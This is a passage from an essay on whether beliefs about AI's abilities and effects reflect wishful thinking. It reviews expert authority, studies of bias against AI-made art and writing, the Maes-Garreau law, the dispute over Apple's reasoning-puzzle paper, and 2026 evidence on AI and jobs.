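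Bad news can also be more convincing when it comes from someone known to want good news. The expert in the original example rejects 10 of the 100 working plans and 70 of the 100 failing ones, so a plan she rejects has a 12.5% chance of working. A more hopeful colleague endorses 99 of the working plans and 80 of the failing ones, so his endorsement raises the probability that a plan works only from 50% to about 55%. But he rejects just 21 plans, of which only one works, so a plan he rejects has about a 5% chance of working.

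The same arithmetic applies to pessimists. If you think a plan has a 50% chance of being good, and a doomer who rejects 90% of good and bad plans alike rejects it, your estimate should stay at 50%.

### Arguments that others can check

In all these cases the expert gave only a verdict. If she also publishes her argument, and you can follow it, her motives matter much less. Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) makes the same point about credentials. A famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each say something surprising about rocks, and at first it is reasonable to believe the geologist and doubt the teenager. But if both then give full, equally good technical arguments, with references that check out, the geologist has at most a small advantage.

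The reason is a matter of what depends on what. In Yudkowsky's analogy, a sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and while it runs there is a 90% chance that the sidewalk is slippery. If you know only that it is night, the chance is 9%. Once you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night made the sidewalk slippery only by way of the sprinkler. In the same way, if something is true there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts come to believe it because of those arguments. An expert's belief is therefore a clue that good arguments exist. Someone who has the arguments in hand doesn't need the clue:

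P(truth | argument, expert's belief) = P(truth | argument)

In words, once you know the argument, learning what the expert believes leaves the probability that the claim is true unchanged.

Comfort can also influence what the expert believes, and it may be why she looked for an argument at all. But it can't change whether a step in the argument is valid. Yudkowsky found a small error in a book by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, whom he greatly admired and who had some fifty years more experience with probability. The difference in experience didn't matter, because anyone could check the algebra.

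The equation holds exactly only in an ideal case. Readers who can't follow the argument still have to take the expert's word, and some steps rest on judgement that took thirty years to acquire. A better authority is also more likely to know of any evidence against the conclusion, which readers won't discover by checking only the evidence they are shown. A comforting motive makes this problem worse, since someone who wants a conclusion may stop looking once she has enough to support it, much as the clever arguer never mentioned box A. Her motives are then a good reason to look for what she left out, and any evidence found that way will count for more than the motives did.

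Whether Ben can fairly bring up Ana's income depends on what she has asked him to accept. If she posts a page of a novel beside a program's translation and marks the mistakes, her income is irrelevant, because anyone who reads both languages can check whether she is right. If she says only that after twenty years she can tell that no machine will ever do it, she is asking Ben to trust her judgement, and he may reasonably say he trusts it less because she has so much to lose.

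## What the evidence says about comfort and belief in AI

Several studies show that people's feelings about AI affect how they judge it, but few show that those people are seeking comfort. A belief dismissed as "cope" may be true even if someone holds it for comfort.

To show that comfort influences belief, a researcher would ideally change how much people want something to be true without changing their evidence. Most available studies do something easier, such as changing the label on a picture.

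### Art and writing

*Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) argues that AI art threatens people's sense that humans are special, because artistic creativity was one of the last abilities that seemed unique to humans. In four experiments with 1,708 participants, people liked the same artwork less when it was labeled as AI-made. The effect was stronger in people who firmly believed that only humans can be creative, according to PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works*. The same article describes Alwin de Rooij's meta-analysis of nearly 200 effect sizes, which found that knowing an image came from an AI changed even how viewers saw its color and brightness.

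People would respond this way if they were protecting a flattering idea of humanity, but also if they had simply learned that machines aren't creative and rated the picture lower for that reason. The experiments show that the belief affects people's taste, but not why they hold the belief.

People also rate poems and stories lower when they think an AI wrote them. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans found this in 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. The average drop was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works. They tried to remove the effect by changing the style and characters, giving the program a name and a gender, and having people first read about how capable AI is. None of this reliably worked, as Dolan (2026) reports in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. The best explanation the researchers found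 was that readers thought the AI's writing was less authentic.

A reader can care about authenticity without being wrong. Someone who enjoys a poem about grief less after learning that no one felt the grief it describes has a preference about where poems come from, not a belief about what AI can do, so the reaction can't be cope in the sense discussed here.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, ran a similar experiment on AI models as well as people. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one story in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 AI models chose which of two passages better matched a given style. Some saw no authorship labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw swapped ones. The table gives the share of choices that went to GPT-4's version.

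| Labels | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Without labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's passages. The bias is the difference between the last two rows, which is 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for the AI models. The effect is small for people (Cohen's *h* = 0.28) and fairly large for the models (0.70).

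The language models were two and a half times as biased against AI's work as people were, though a model presumably has no career or human pride to protect. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learned the bias from people during training. People could also learn it from each other, so the bias alone doesn't show that anyone is comforting themselves.

### Threats to identity and work

Benoît Monin and Erik Santoro looked at the threat more directly. They split about 800 people into two groups and had one read an article on the AI revolution and the other an article on trees. Both groups then rated how essential each of 20 traits is to being human. Stanford GSB reports that those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that people think machines lack, such as morality and personality. This looks like a defensive shift toward traits that AI doesn't threaten, but it could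 also be a reasonable response to a question about what makes humans different, since the article had just given readers something new to compare humans with.

*Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026), a conference abstract that summarizes ten studies, is the research closest to the cope charge. Wang finds that people who see the relationship between humans and AI as zero-sum feel that AI threatens human identity. They respond with what Wang calls "competence denial" and refuse to identify with AI. The effect is stronger when the AI outperforms humans at the task. If this holds up, some people doubt AI's abilities partly because those abilities threaten them, which is what Ben accuses Ana of. But the abstract does not report sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much of anyone's doubt this explains.

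Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, tested whether people misread evidence they don't like. In two experiments whose hypotheses they had registered in advance, they gave German citizens simple statistics on how well an AI had allocated parking permits, driven cars or predicted which prisoners would reoffend. In all three cases, people were more likely to read the numbers correctly when the numbers suited their attitude to AI. Hemesath and Tepe call the effect substantial and robust.

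This is good evidence of motivated reasoning, but both people who like AI and people who dislike it misread results that conflict with their view. The motive is to protect an existing attitude, which needn't be a comforting one. Someone who finds AI sinister may read the figures in a way that keeps them frightened.

People can also underrate AI without any motive to do so. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) tested how people judge ChatGPT's ability from its answers to school mathematics questions, and paid them for accurate guesses. It starts from the fact that a person who fails an easy question probably can't answer a hard one. People apply the same rule to AI, which often fails at easy things and succeeds at hard ones. Somebody who watches a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may therefore sincerely conclude that it is bad at mathematics.

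When more workers see AI as a threat to jobs in general than to their own, they aren't necessarily comforting themselves. Of more than 1,500 American workers in EIG's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, 24% called AI a direct threat to their own career, while 42% called it a threat to jobs more broadly. Both figures could be accurate. If AI were going to ruin a quarter of careers and everyone knew which ones, 25% of workers would report a threat to themselves and 100% would report a threat to jobs in general.

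Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, used a Pew Research Center survey to examine whether such a gap comes from denial or inexperience. In the survey, 71% of workers expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally, and about 40% expected one on themselves. Ford reasoned that if the gap came from denial, it should be widest among people who use AI a lot, because they know its flaws and can tell themselves that it could never do their job, whereas if it came from inexperience, it should be narrowest among them.

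The gap between what people expected for workers generally and what they expected for themselves was narrower among heavy AI users than among light users. Light users who expected a major impact on workers generally were about 40 percentage points more likely than other light users to expect one on themselves. Among heavy users, the difference was about 50 points. Ford compared 5,145 workers and adjusted for age, income, industry and other traits.

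That is weak evidence against denial. Pew ran the survey in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so "heavy use" can't mean what it does now. Workers who choose to use AI may also differ from the rest in ways Ford couldn't measure. And a "major" impact isn't necessarily bad, so some of those heavy users may have been looking forward to it.

In a study by Menon and Zhang, telling people that human-level AI could arrive soon barely changed how much they worried about their jobs, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. Participants may have been shutting out bad news or may not have believed the forecast.

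Some people with a lot to lose from AI do say they worry about it. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of 6,224 people in several countries, found that workers who care most about status were highly concerned that AI would take over their own jobs, and less concerned about its effects on society. If they were adopting the comfortable belief that the trouble will happen to somebody else, we would expect the reverse.

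Young mathematicians are an even clearer case. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before October 6, when OpenAI released hundreds of results its AI had produced.

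These people had spent years preparing for a career and would surely have liked to think it was safe, but 70% said it had become less so. The survey didn't measure motive, so it can't show whether the other 30% were comforting themselves or were in fields where AI had made less difference. Some of the 70% may also still have been too hopeful.

### The Maes-Garreau law

Optimists about technology face their own version of the charge. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, proposed the "Maes-Garreau law", which says that people who predict a wonderful technology tend to date its arrival just before they expect to die, in time for it to save them. Pattie Maes of MIT had collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and found that each forecaster's date fell around his own seventieth birthday. Her data no longer exist, according to AI Impacts'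 *The Maes-Garreau Law*.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) checked the law against a database of predictions going back to 1950. The forecaster's year of death could be estimated for 55 predictions of human-level AI. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) put the arrival of AI within five years of that date.

AI Impacts later ran another test on a newer version of the database. If everyone expected to live to 80 and predicted that AI would arrive in the year they expected to die, a 30-year-old would predict AI in 50 years and a 70-year-old in 10. Age and predicted waiting time would then have a correlation of −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, almost zero.

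Forecasts of human-level AI don't appear to follow the forecasters' lifespans, but this is evidence against only one kind of wishful thinking. Human-level AI wouldn't necessarily save anyone from death, and AI Impacts thinks forecasts may still follow lifespans for technologies that would, such as copying minds. It also suggests testing whether people who expect AI to be good for the world expect it sooner than others do.

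Armstrong and Sotala found more support for a rival theory, that forecasters put AI 15 to 25 years away. That is close enough to make their work seem important, but far enough that nobody can prove them wrong during their careers. About a third of expert predictions fell 16 to 25 years ahead, and the share for non-experts was similar.

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column of their spreadsheet. It recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so some people appeared in both groups. When Armstrong redid the analysis with better categories, 54% of the predictions by researchers working on general AI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. Wishful thinking could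 explain the difference, but so could the fact that people who already think general AI is close are more likely to work on it. The error doesn't affect the test of the Maes-Garreau law, which didn't use that column.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper reporting that "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, fail completely once a puzzle becomes complex enough. Some people dismissed the finding as self-serving, because Apple was behind its competitors in AI and had an interest in showing that their products didn't work.

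The researchers gave four kinds of puzzle to pairs of models. In each pair, one model reasoned at length and the other answered directly. The models that answered directly did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored zero on the hardest.

The best known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of *n* disks with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the player must first move the *n* − 1 disks above it out of the way, then move them back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three disks need 7 moves, ten need 1,023 and fifteen need 32,767.

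Critics objected that the models didn't have room to list every move, as the test required. The limit was 64,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, and each move takes about ten. A list for 13 disks would need about 82,000 tokens, and one for 15 more than 300,000, so a model would score zero on puzzles of that size however well it reasoned.

Alex Lawsen made this objection in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and thanked Anthropic's Claude Opus for "doing the bulk of the writing". Anyone who dismissed Apple's paper because of who wrote it could have dismissed this reply for the same reason. Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of writing out the solution, and reported that they did this very well. He also noticed that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles, in which a boat must carry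 people across under certain rules, had no solution, and that Apple had marked the models wrong for not finding one.

Lawsen's reply also had flaws. An early version greatly overestimated how much text the Hanoi answers needed, which made the limit seem to explain more failures than it did. His test was small, and a model could have written the Hanoi program from memory, since textbooks have printed it for decades. Lawsen later said he had meant the paper partly as a joke and hadn't expected people to take it so seriously.

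Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, defended Apple in *Seven Replies to the Viral Apple Reasoning Paper* (2025). He granted that the output limit was a fair point about the largest puzzles, but noted that models had also failed with eight disks, which takes only 255 moves and fits easily within the limit. He thought that if a model could solve the puzzle only by writing code, this supported his view that AI needs to combine language models with conventional programs.

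Marcus is right that the limit can't explain the failures at eight disks, but those failures don't show that the models can't reason either. Suppose a model knows the method but gets one move in a hundred wrong. It will complete three disks 93% of the time, eight disks about 8% of the time, and ten disks about once in 30,000 attempts. On a graph this would look like a collapse, even though the model's reasoning hadn't changed. Apple's researchers had some evidence against this explanation, because the models began to think less as the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the models failed.

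The impossible puzzles and the ones too long to write out should not have counted against the models, as anyone can confirm with a little arithmetic. The failures on shorter puzzles were real, so users had good reason not to trust those models with long lists of exact steps. It remained unclear whether these failures revealed a fundamental limit. Apple's market position did not help answer any of these questions, much as Lewis would have expected.

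### Carl's two kinds of cope, in 2026

In January 2025, Noah Carl used "cope" both for the belief that AI can't do much and for the belief that its effects on society will be largely good. Later evidence has counted against the first belief. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem for which nobody could predict when a solution would come, and remarked that its age suggested it wouldn't be solved soon.

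Sceptics who made narrower claims may have been more accurate. Alpöge guided Claude's approach for much of the way, so the proof doesn't refute someone who doubts only that AI can run a long project unsupervised. Sceptics about particular dates have often been right, too. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review on LessWrong, found that the forecasts it checked for 2025 had mostly overestimated AI's progress. But the reviewer preferred specific, short-term forecasts, which people who expect rapid change may make more often.

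The second belief is harder to judge, because the evidence on work is mixed. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but the number of software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. MIT Sloan reported these findings in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). They count against both the optimistic expectation that AI would have made everyone much richer by now and the expectation that it would have replaced programmers. They also give some support to the journalists whom Mounk accused of cope for saying that AI's economic impact is overstated.

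The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. They attributed the gap to people firms never hired, not to layoffs, and named AI only as a possible cause, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). The gap is bad news for graduates looking for office work, but it doesn't show what AI's overall effects on society will be.

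The hopes that Yudkowsky called "hopium" and Shapira called "cope" have no record to check yet, because nobody has built a superintelligence.
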